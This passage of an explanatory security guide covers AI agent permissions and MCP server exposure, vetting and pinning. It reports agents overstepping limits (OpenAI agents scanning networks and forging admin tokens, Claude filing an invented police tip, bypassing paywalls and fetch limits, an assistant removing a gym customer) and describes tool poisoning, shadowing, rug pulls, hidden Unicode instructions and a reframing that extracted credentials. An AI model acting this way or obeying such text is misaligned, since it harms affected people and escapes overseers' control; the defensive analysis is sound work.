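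A review would have found much of this access. Many runs shared a credential with write access, though they only needed to download packages, and the package server could reach the internet. At Hugging Face, workers that opened strangers' files could also reach production credentials. A review could have reduced what the previously unknown software flaws exposed, though it would not have found the flaws.

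OpenAI also had a chance to stop the run earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network, and responders found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

No outsider gave hostile instructions to the OpenAI agents, or to Claude in the cases that Anthropic made public on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the Claude cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

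*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that the form was a police department's tip page, where Claude entered an invented tip. Anthropic found most of the cases in a transcript review that began in July. It had deliberately given some of the tests internet access so that it could grade Claude on real tasks. The access involved was therefore ordinary, but a tool that can fill in any web form can also send police a false report.

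Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how common this behaviour is. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such actions reliably. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported that the tools blocked every case it had described. The tools needed to pass that test, but it is a weak one because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

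In a similar case in August, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to an ABC News report highlighted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the change.

The security firm Aikido then built a simulated gym with a flawed booking interface. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the model exploited the flaw in 9 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate in that simulation could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, but even 55% would be too high to ignore. The most dependable fix is for the gym's server to reject any request to change another customer's place, whoever sends it. The appliance company's orders and refunds servers need the same kind of check.

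### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | How much one stolen key opens | Misuse of that agent's own permissions | More accounts to manage |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Later use of a stolen token | Misuse while the token is valid | Long tasks fail if a token expires |
| Read-only access by default | Changes and deletions | Leaks of anything the agent can read | Staff make the changes |
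| Human approval | Harmful actions that a reviewer recognises | Harmful requests that look routine | Reviewers' time |
| Isolation | Connections to other systems | Anything an allowed service can reach | Tasks that need the web fail |
| Rule against the dangerous combination | Routes for leaking data | Harmful actions that move no data | The company splits or drops some tasks |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of approved agents. It also recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't listed. The guidance includes no measurements of how much this helps. OpenAI's experience suggests that it helps but is not enough, since removing the shared credential did not stop the agents from communicating.

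An agent's own identity also does not show who asked it to act. Since 2020, OAuth has had an extension called token exchange, which can produce a token that identifies both a clerk and the agent working for her. A server can then refuse anything the clerk could not do herself. That would have protected the firewall logs in the earlier example, but not the addresses in the toaster example, because clerks are allowed to look those up. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that standards for agents are still immature. For identities, it suggests managed identity services, public key infrastructure or decentralised identifiers, without choosing between them.

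The agency also recommends credentials that expire when a job ends. If the owners of the 14 Hugging Face keys had used short-lived or read-only ones, the agents could not have used those keys to publish files. Expiry does not help if an attacker can issue new tokens. Agents at OpenAI obtained a signing key and used it to create new administrator tokens whenever they needed them. The company should therefore protect signing keys more strictly than tokens.

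Human approval works best on a few important actions. If the appliance company's assistant issues 200 refunds a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each, approval takes 100 minutes a day, but checking only the 20 largest takes 10 minutes. If only refunds above $50 need approval, an attacker could still take $10,000 in 200 refunds of $50, so the company also needs a daily limit. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never the agent. In a July follow-up, the Directorate (2026) called for ways to halt an agent during a task and reverse its actions. Holding each refund for an hour before payment would give the company time to stop the agent and cancel the refund.

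Some developers use another model as the reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI ran its own automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Automatic review takes far less staff time than human approval. However, OpenAI tested its reviewer on an incident that had already happened, and Rehberger's attack shows that a classifier can miss an attack that has been carefully split into parts.

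The surrounding software and instructions strongly affect what models do unprompted. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that adding the system prompt and software from its products cut the rate at which models attacked infrastructure by more than 99%. If models had attacked in one run in ten before, they would still attack in up to one in 1,000. The tests did not measure how well models resist hostile text.

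Isolation does not depend on how the model behaves, but it has to block indirect connections too. OpenAI now bars high-risk test runs from reaching the internet, even through another service, and enforces the ban with two independent layers of network controls. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling in the recent evaluations it checked, but it did find models using settings that engineers had misconfigured. Isolation can also make a system much less useful, as when Anthropic gave up live internet access in its evaluations.

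The appliance company can prevent the dangerous combination by splitting the clerks' assistant into two agents. The first reads the complaint and has no tools. It passes on only an order number and a fault chosen from a fixed list, neither of which can carry the fraudster's instruction. The second agent uses them to look up the order and draft a reply. The reply will be less personal because the second agent never sees the customer's own words, but adding a free-text summary would allow the fraudster's instruction to reach that agent again.

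For now, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, which would rule out letting them issue refunds. The appliance company could still let its assistant collect the order number and the reason for a return, then have an ordinary program check the purchase, date and amount before issuing the refund.

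## Finding MCP servers that answer to anyone

The controls on the appliance company's agents don't stop a stranger from calling the refunds server directly, so the company has to test each MCP server separately. This is fairly easy once the tester knows what messages clients and servers exchange.

### What clients and servers send each other

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a plain-text format in which each request names a method and its parameters. Suppose a customer asks the support assistant where her kettle is. The assistant's client sends the orders server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns a list giving each tool's name, plain-English description and accepted parameters. The host adds this list to the model's input, and the model chooses the order lookup tool. The client then sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and her order number, and the server returns the order's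 details.

The catalogue helps attackers as well as models. An attacker may have to guess what an ordinary web interface does, but MCP has a standard request for listing a server's tools. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that one generic client can therefore scan any MCP server.

The host starts a local server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Outsiders cannot connect to it because it has no network address. A remote server receives the same messages over HTTP, the protocol that websites use.

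A single setting may be enough to turn a local MCP server into a remote one. Cruz, a researcher at the security ratings firm Bitsight, demonstrates this in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* with DBHub, an MCP server that connects to databases. Cruz started DBHub with an option that made it available over HTTP, then connected Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, to it. The assistant listed the tables in a sample database and printed the employee table without logging in. An engineer who used the same option to share a real database with a colleague could expose it to everyone who can reach the machine.

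Before July 2026, every MCP connection opened with a handshake. The client sent an "initialize" request with its protocol version and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. A remote server could also issue a session ID for the client to repeat in later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of the handshake and sessions in the version of July 28, 2026. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can handle it. Clients can still look up a server's capabilities first with a new "server/discover" request.

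This change affects scanning, because the main surveys of open servers identified them by their reply to "initialize". The company's scanner should send both "initialize" and the new requests, because "initialize" alone may miss servers that support only the July version, and the new requests alone may miss older servers.

### Authorisation in five versions

| Version | Main change to authorisation |
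|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required |
| March 2025 | Rules for using OAuth |
| June 2025 | Each token works with one named server |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to register |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a response, and the older way of registering is deprecated |

The first version of MCP required no authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way of connecting programs on one machine. In March 2025, the protocol added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In its current form, a server rejects any request without a token and directs the client to an authorisation server. The user logs in there through a browser and approves the access, and the authorisation server issues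 the client a token to include in every later request.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June required clients to name the MCP server they want a token for. Otherwise, a malicious email server could take the token an assistant sent it and use it on an orders server. Under the current rules, a server must reject any token not issued for it and must not pass such tokens on. Since the June version, MCP servers also no longer issue tokens or handle logins themselves, as Parecki (2025) explained.

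An authorisation server must also identify the program requesting access. With dynamic client registration, any program can register itself by sending a request. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification recommended that clients identify themselves by a web address instead. The authorisation server reads a document at that address to check where it may send the user after login. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, which still works.

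July's new check protects clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker could trick such a client into sending a login code from one server to another. The client must now record which authorisation server it is using and reject a response that contains a different server's name. However, authorisation servers are not yet required to include their name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

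Authorisation is still optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that remote servers "should" follow the OAuth rules and that local servers should instead take credentials from their environment. A remote server that lets anyone issue refunds can therefore comply fully with the protocol.

OAuth does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account, and 96.6% of the servers had a flaw in dynamic registration. But the researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and excluded 316 behind strict company access controls. The findings therefore apply to servers open to any client, and not necessarily to every OAuth server.

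### Testing a server the company owns

The tester starts with no login and goes one step further each time.

| Step | Expected result on a private server | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Connect from outside the company | No connection, or a 401 error (login required) | The server's name and version |
| List the tools | 401 error | A catalogue of what the server can do |
| Call a harmless, read-only tool | 401 error | Whatever that tool returns |
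| Look up an invented customer planted in the database | No record | Probably every real customer too |

The server may not be at the main address, so the tester should try common paths. Cruz's scan used "/mcp", "/sse" and the root, and the security firm Knostic also tried paths such as "/api/mcp". The tester should repeat the steps from inside the office network, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could use an open server.

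If the server rejects all of these requests, the tester should try bad credentials. An expired token and a token for a different server should both produce a 401 error. A read-only token should produce a 403 error, which means insufficient permission, when the tester uses it to request a refund. Tests of tools that change data should run on a copy of the server. Wiz did not call any such tools in its research, to avoid damaging other people's systems.

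An open catalogue is not always a fault. Wiz notes that a well-built server can list its tools to anyone and still reject their calls, and some servers are public on purpose. If the appliance company offered a public server for searching its product manuals, strangers should be able to use it. The company would need to check that the server's own credentials can open only the manuals.

Tools that fetch web addresses also need a test for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that the attacker can't reach directly. On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for its service identity. The tester can put a harmless page on an internal address and ask the tool to fetch it. If the page comes back, a stranger could use the tool to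 explore the internal network. The company should then limit the tool to approved destinations, block its access to the metadata service and reduce the service identity's permissions.

Wiz obtained temporary cloud credentials in this way from a small number of servers. Some servers offer an AI agent as a tool, and the agent can run commands on the machine. These servers need to require a login rather than rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. One such agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but provided them when Wiz's researchers described the same action as routine maintenance.

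### What 100 exposed servers give away

Wiz found at least one MCP server exposed to the internet in about one in six of the cloud environments with MCP, or about 13% of all the environments in its data. Its percentages imply that, of every 100 exposed servers, about 70 list their tools to a stranger, 42 return real data when the stranger calls a tool, and 10 expose a sensitive system.

If each group falls within the one before it, 28 of the 100 servers list their tools without returning data, and 32 return data without exposing anything Wiz considered sensitive. A survey that only checked whether servers list their tools would therefore count seven servers for every one that exposes a sensitive system. Wiz does not give the number of servers behind these percentages, so they could be less precise than they look. The percentages also do not show how many servers would let a stranger change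 or delete records, because Wiz did not try to do either.

In one of the worst cases, a server returned a named person's retirement account balance without requiring a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that contained security cases and passwords, and a third let anyone query every database connected to it. Wiz found that some of the open servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies.

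These exposures are hard to notice for much the same reason that a hijacked agent's actions are. The MCP server uses its own stored credentials for every call, so the order database records a valid query from the same account whether the assistant or a stranger made the request. There are no failed logins or denied requests to trigger an alert.

The caller's identity is missing, so the company has to log it on the MCP server itself, along with the tool called and its parameters. It can then compare the server's log with the assistant's. An order lookup with no matching conversation came from somewhere other than the assistant. This check finds an unknown caller only after the data has left, so Wiz recommends preventing the problem by requiring a login or limiting what the stored credentials can access. For servers that run an agent, Wiz also recommends logging the prompts, which may be the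 only place where an attack is visible.

### Padilla's tests of 414 servers

Most surveys only list tools or check for a login. In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) also sent test inputs to the tools. Padilla searched eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries and scan databases, and ran four scans between July 15 and 24, 2026. The scans confirmed 640 different MCP servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them with a program that looks for weaknesses such as running database commands hidden in a search term.

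The study found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the servers' maintainers. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix them. One public vulnerability allowed SQL injection in a document-search server, and its maintainer has released a patch. In another server, a tool inserted the caller's text directly into a model's system prompt, so anyone could rewrite the model's standing instructions.

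Padilla's evidence for a third case, an SSRF flaw, is weaker. When the tool received the address of Amazon's metadata service, it took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally replies in a fraction of a second, so a blocked connection that timed out could also explain it. Padilla did not retrieve any credentials, so it remains unclear whether they were accessible.

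The automated tests flagged many more problems than the 68, including command injection on 38 servers and SSRF on 29. Padilla had not measured how often the program is wrong and advises treating these counts as estimates. The 68 are more reliable because Padilla checked each by hand.

The study's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers, or 380 of 414, lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so the share with no login could be lower. Padilla blurs this difference in the discussion by referring to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". The only scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Zhou's team found a higher share, 40.55% of 7,973 servers, with another 29% using fixed tokens or keys and about 30% using OAuth.

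The choice of servers also affects the 91.8%. Padilla could not test servers that immediately rejected every request, which probably include many of the best protected. The paper states that testing covered only servers that required no authentication, but it also describes some of them as using fixed tokens, which is hard to reconcile. Either way, the figure can't be generalized to all MCP servers.

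Padilla counts 687 tools, across the 640 servers, that can run system commands without a login. This figure also needs checking before anyone repeats it, because Censys had earlier reported exactly 687 services with system-control tools in a different and much larger set. Padilla cites Censys for other figures but does not explain the match. Censys inferred what its 687 services do from the names of their tools, and only about 90 had a tool called "run_command" or something similar.

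Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Some may have been experiments that their owners switched off, and others may have been briefly offline. If the appliance company scanned monthly, it could miss a test server that was open for a weekend. Padilla also found that servers with the most severe ratings were less likely to disappear, with 9 of 41 gone after three days.

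Padilla sorts the findings into ten categories, MCP01 to MCP10. This "MCP Security Top 10" is Padilla's own list and has no connection with OWASP, which has a separate MCP Top 10. A buyer who receives a report citing "MCP08" should ask which list it refers to.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals range from hundreds of servers to more than 21,000, mainly because researchers counted different things. Knostic's count dates from August 2025 or earlier, since *No Auth, No Control* (Anvilogic, 2025) reported it that month. Bitsight's count dates from December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

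| Source | Date | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | By August 2025 | 1,862 | Servers found through the scan database Shodan |
| Cruz, for Bitsight | December 2025 | About 1,000 | Servers that listed their tools without authorisation |
| Censys | April 28, 2026 | 12,520 | Services that replied to MCP messages |
| Censys | May 6, 2026 | Over 21,000 | Servers in the same dataset eight days later |
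| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Live servers, with or without a login |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Servers confirmed in at least one of four scans |

Bitsight's total is lower than Knostic's, although it came later, because Cruz left out servers that required authorisation and tried only three paths on each likely address. Knostic checked 119 of the servers it found by hand, and all of them listed their tools without a login. This is less surprising given that Knostic's program confirmed a server only if it completed a handshake without credentials, which would have excluded servers that require a login from the first message.

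Censys counted services, and one machine can run many. The 12,520 services it found were at 8,758 internet addresses, one of which had 177. About 9% of the services offered no tools or data. The figure of 21,000 also comes from Censys, in an update to its report. The count rose by two-thirds in eight days, but much of the increase probably came from Censys's scanners finding servers that already existed, since it had started scanning for MCP only on April 24. The report's breakdown by type of tool still describes the earlier, smaller set.

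Other counts come from directories. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers 15,465 servers that the security firm OX found listed in marketplaces, some of them at expired domains. Using data from another directory, Aleinikov (2026) found in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. This is higher than Zhou's 40.55%, but the two studies drew on different sources, so the difference isn't evidence that security got worse.

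Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers used the original November 2024 version of MCP, while Censys found 89.4% on the March 2025 version, which it wrongly calls the latest. Their scanners may have caused the difference. In the old handshake, the client proposes a version and the server accepts it if it can, so a scanner that proposes the 2024 version will also get that version back from newer servers that support it. Wiz's suggestion that servers lack logins because they run an old version is therefore uncertain.

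None of these totals measures how much sensitive data is exposed. Zhou's team checked a random sample of the servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database whose owner had forgotten to add a login. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

### The NSA's guidance

In guidance on MCP released on May 20, the NSA (2026) advises organisations to scan their own networks regularly for MCP servers that require no login, run outdated software, lack approval or have unrestricted internet connections. Servers may change ports, so the NSA recommends comparing each scan with the previous one. It names several standalone scanning tools but gives no measurements of how well they work.

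For private data, the NSA prefers a server that runs locally. It also recommends sending all outgoing connections through a filtering proxy, a program that allows only approved destinations. If a stranger got the appliance company's orders server to fetch an unapproved outside address, the proxy would block the request. The proxy would not stop the stranger from getting order data in the server's ordinary replies, so the server still needs a login.

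The NSA also recommends running each tool in a sandbox and checking every parameter against strict rules. Like CoSAI, it recommends logging every tool call. It suggests adding a digital signature and an expiry time to important messages so that an attacker cannot alter them or resend them later. Signatures are not part of MCP, so both ends have to support them. The appliance company could add them to its own orders server but would need the payment provider's cooperation for refunds.

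Part of the guidance is out of date because it warns about attackers hijacking MCP sessions, which the July version removed. The related risk of stolen tokens remains.

### Protecting each server or using a gateway

The company can add a login to every server or send all MCP traffic through a shared gateway that checks each caller before passing the request on. With separate logins, a mistake on one server leaves the others protected. But each team has to get its own login right, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. A gateway lets one team maintain the login, permissions and logs for all the servers, which becomes more attractive as the company adds servers.

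The July version made gateways simpler to build. Each request to a remote server must now include its method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, so a gateway can allow order lookups and block refunds without reading the rest of the message. The headers are safe to rely on only if they match the message. The company should test this on a copy of the system by sending a request with the lookup tool in the header and the refund tool in the body, and confirming that the server rejects it. To limit the size of refunds, the gateway needs more than the tool's name, so it has to read the message or the server has to require the amount in a separate header.

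A gateway doesn't protect the orders server if callers can reach the server directly. The server must therefore accept connections only from the gateway, and the outside test should try the server's own address as well as the gateway's. The gateway is also a valuable target, as are gateways that hold keys for many models. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

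Some companies can avoid giving their MCP servers a public address. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a preview feature that connects Claude to servers inside a private network without opening them to the internet. It also describes centrally managed logins, where an administrator approves a server once and employees get access through their existing work accounts. Both features help with staff tools, but neither replaces checking that a particular customer may see a particular order.

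With only three servers, the appliance company does not need a gateway yet. It can keep the orders and email servers on a private network, require a token on each, and give the orders server a database account that can read only the order table. The payment provider runs the refunds server, so the company cannot change its login. The company can ask the provider to accept calls only from the company's addresses, then call the server from a home connection without a token to confirm that it rejects the call.

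## Vetting MCP servers that may mislead an agent or change after approval

A login keeps strangers from using an MCP server, but it doesn't protect an agent from the server itself. Outsiders wrote the refunds and email servers that the appliance company's assistant uses. Both servers send text that goes into the model's input, and either could change after the company approves it.

### How a server can steer an agent

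The model reads every connected server's tool descriptions, so anyone who writes one can use it to try to instruct the model. This attack is called tool poisoning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description includes an instruction to read a private key file first and pass the contents along as a "sidenote". The model opens the file with the host's own file tool and sends the key to the server with the numbers. The attack works even if the server's code has no bugs.

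A server can also put instructions in its replies. Li and Gao made a tool fail with an error message about a missing parameter, which led the model to fetch the private data. This attack worked more often than poisoned descriptions, and a reviewer who read only the descriptions would miss it.

One server can influence calls to another because the same model receives every server's tool descriptions. Li and Gao call this tool shadowing. For example, a calculator's description might include an instruction to send all outgoing email to an attacker's address. When a clerk asks the assistant to write to a customer, the model calls the genuine email tool with that address. The calculator's log has no record of the attack because the calculator never runs.

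Tool names can also collide. If two connected servers both offer a tool named "send_email", the host has to distinguish between them to call the right one. Li and Gao found that the code editor Cursor always called the tool listed first, even when the model had selected the other. Cursor's maker classified this as a functional issue.

Registries, the public directories where developers list their servers, also contain servers with nearly identical names. On npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about 80% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers may be honest, but someone who guesses a name can easily install the wrong package.

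A server can also become malicious after it is approved, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists several forms, including rewritten descriptions, new code behind an unchanged description and an address that now leads to an attacker's machine. Someone other than the original developer can make the change. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 that pointed to renamed ones. Anyone could register those old account names and publish a different server at the listed address.

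### How often registry entries change

Kraishan (2026) downloaded the complete official MCP registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
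| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts a change as silent if a server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Correcting a typo in a description counts, so many of these changes are probably harmless. The percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers changed and 17% changed silently.

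The 370 moves are more worrying, because a client could keep using a familiar name while its requests went to a new machine. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify anyone when a server moves.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation is typically out of date the same day. This overstates the problem, because the median excludes servers that never changed, and a developer who corrects a new listing within hours may not have any users yet.

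*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry from April 30 to July 28 and found much slower change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed at all, and the description changed in 3.3%. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding in a code scan. Careless maintenance probably causes both. Frequent silent changes are therefore a reason to look at a server more closely, but not evidence of an attack.

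### Why the registry cannot show changes to tools

Neither study measured tool descriptions, the text that steers a model. A registry entry holds a short description of the server, its packages, its address and its publication dates, but has no field for tools, so none of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition. Bharti tracked the server description, which is limited to 100 characters.

Clients get tool definitions from the server itself, so the payment provider could rewrite a tool's description or add a new tool without changing its registry entry. It could also send different descriptions to different customers.

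Changes in a tool's behavior are even harder to see. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated test calls to tools on 16 servers. Seven tools began responding differently, although every server still reported the same version number.

### Correcting a scanner's count

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner matches patterns in the code's text, so some of its findings are wrong. To measure its precision, the share of findings that are real, Kraishan manually checked 42 findings of each kind except tool poisoning, which the scanner never reported.

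| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Permissions that are too broad | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Poorly protected secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
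| Passes on a caller's token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

The correction multiplies the share of servers flagged by the precision. For network access without authentication, that gives

9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

The scanner's raw count overstates command injection about sixfold, because a text pattern rarely shows whether a caller's input reaches a system command. Correcting for false positives lowers the share for all high-severity weaknesses combined from 11.1% to about 7.6%. A team could reasonably let a scanner block a release over an unpinned dependency, but somebody should trace a reported command injection before acting on it.

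Each correction rests on one person's judgement of 42 findings, so the 6.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4% to 7.9%. The corrections also remove false alarms without adding the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real flaws in two, both of which passed on a caller's token. If those 120 were typical of the 248,817 files scanned, about 4,000 files would contain missed flaws, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings. The 0.54% for passing on tokens may therefore be far too low.

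Kraishan's scan found no tool poisoning, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kraishan estimates that at most 0.03% of servers are poisoned, which assumes that all 14,353 were checked. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and the same calculation for those gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning is still rare, although a pattern search would miss disguised instructions. *AgentBound* (2025) cites a much higher rate of 5%, but that figure represents only about four servers, because it comes from an earlier study that ran a poisoning scanner on 73.

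### Two other counts of vulnerable servers

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. One server can appear in several registries, so the number of distinct servers is smaller. They scanned code from four of the registries and reported 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Both totals add up the four registries' counts, so they may also include duplicates. Most of the 18 were demonstrations of the attack.

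Li and Gao manually checked 41 of the servers their scanner had flagged as vulnerable and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. This figure is not comparable with Kraishan's 17% for command injection, because Li and Gao judged whole servers, all from one registry, and their scanner covered several kinds of flaw.

In October 2026, news sites such as GBHackers reported 253 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, identifies the original study as *ToFu*, by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026). Their program runs a server's tools with hostile input and checks whether they break the limits in their own descriptions, for example by opening a file outside the permitted folder. It found 508 candidate vulnerabilities, which the researchers reduced to 253 by rejecting 103 after manual checks and merging 152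 duplicates.

Only three of the 253 faults let a caller run system commands, and 64 gave access to files outside the permitted folder. More than two-thirds were milder: a tool repeated hostile input in its output or let a caller insert false lines into a log. These are mostly coding mistakes rather than deliberate traps, but they matter because a misled model can supply the hostile input.

The program found bugs in 118 of the 273 servers it tested, or 43%. That rate does not apply to MCP servers in general, because the researchers started with 13,875 listings and kept only servers that had at least ten stars on GitHub, were written in either of two programming languages, and ran on their test machine. Many of the others needed an account or an outside service.

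Ananto and colleagues also ran other tools on the same 273 servers. Cisco's MCP scanner flagged 46 servers, and CodeQL, a general code checker, flagged 95. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, almost the same number as the researchers' own program, but the two agreed on only 71. A larger study of running servers, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, 2026), also found wide disagreement between scanners. AI reviewers can also produce many false alarms. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI agent that reported 17,558 flaws in MCP servers. A different model re-examined 2,287 of them and kept only 438.

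### Vetting a server before connecting it

The appliance company can start with the email package's publisher. A registry listing proves little. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the security firm OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it without a security review. Popularity is also a poor guide, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. The reviewer should follow the link from the project's own website and check that the GitHub account still belongs to the same developers.

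Next, the reviewer requests the list of tools from the server and reads the raw text, including the parameters, because the host's display may not show everything. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines instructions written in characters that are invisible on screen but that a model can read. A short program can flag these characters.

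Warning signs include text addressed to the model, mentions of other tools or private files, claims of priority, requests for secrecy, and parameters the tool doesn't need, such as the calculator's "sidenote". Some of these have innocent explanations. Li and Gao found an email tool whose description included an instruction to use another tool afterwards to clear the message from the inbox. The developer probably meant to help, but on a host with two similarly named tools, the wrong one might run.

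The reviewer also reads the code to see what the tools return, including error messages, and whether they check their input. A scanner can help, but a clean result is weak evidence that a server is safe. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected only four of 120 malicious servers built for the study. The company cannot read the payment provider's code, so for the refunds server it has to rely more on its contract with the provider and on limits such as a maximum refund.

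An MCP server's first run needs the same isolation and logging as a downloaded model's, plus fictional customer data for the tools to work on. Even servers that aren't malicious can cause damage. During Ananto's tests, one server deleted files outside its own folder and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

Finally, the company gives the server only the credentials it needs. For the email server, that is a key that can send from the support address but not read the mailbox. The company can prevent the redirected email described earlier by having ordinary code take the recipient's address from the order record instead of letting the model supply it.

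### Pinning what the company approved

To detect later changes, the host records a hash of each approved tool definition. The hash covers the server's identity and address and the tool's name, description and parameters, arranged in a fixed order. The host recalculates it every time it fetches the tool list. If the hash differs, the host shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side and withholds the tool from the model until the reviewer approves the change.

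The host has to prepare the text in exactly the same way each time before hashing it. Bharti once compared hashes without first removing extra spaces, a step the original program had included, and wrongly marked 34 of 781 records as out of date.

Bharti used registry descriptions to test checking only the servers that change often. Checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Comparing every hash takes little compute, and the number of reviews should be manageable. Bharti counted about two description changes a day for every 1,000 entries, so a company with 50 typical servers would review one about every ten days. Tool definitions may change more or less often than that.

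The company should also pin the email package's version. The usual command for starting a JavaScript server, npx, downloads the newest release every time if the configuration specifies "latest".

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same, and a hash of the definition will not detect this. *ProbeID* tests for such changes by sending fixed requests and comparing the responses with earlier ones. In an experiment with a rug pull, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. In another test, it refused only three of seven changes that came through registries. For three of the four it accepted, it had only one recorded test call to compare with, which was too few for it to refuse any change. The appliance company could run a similar check by regularly refunding a small test order and confirming that the right amount reaches the right account.

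### How clients handled hostile servers

In *MCPSECBENCH*, published in February 2026, Yang, Gao and colleagues tried each of 17 attacks 15 times on three products. The table gives the success rates for the attacks described above.

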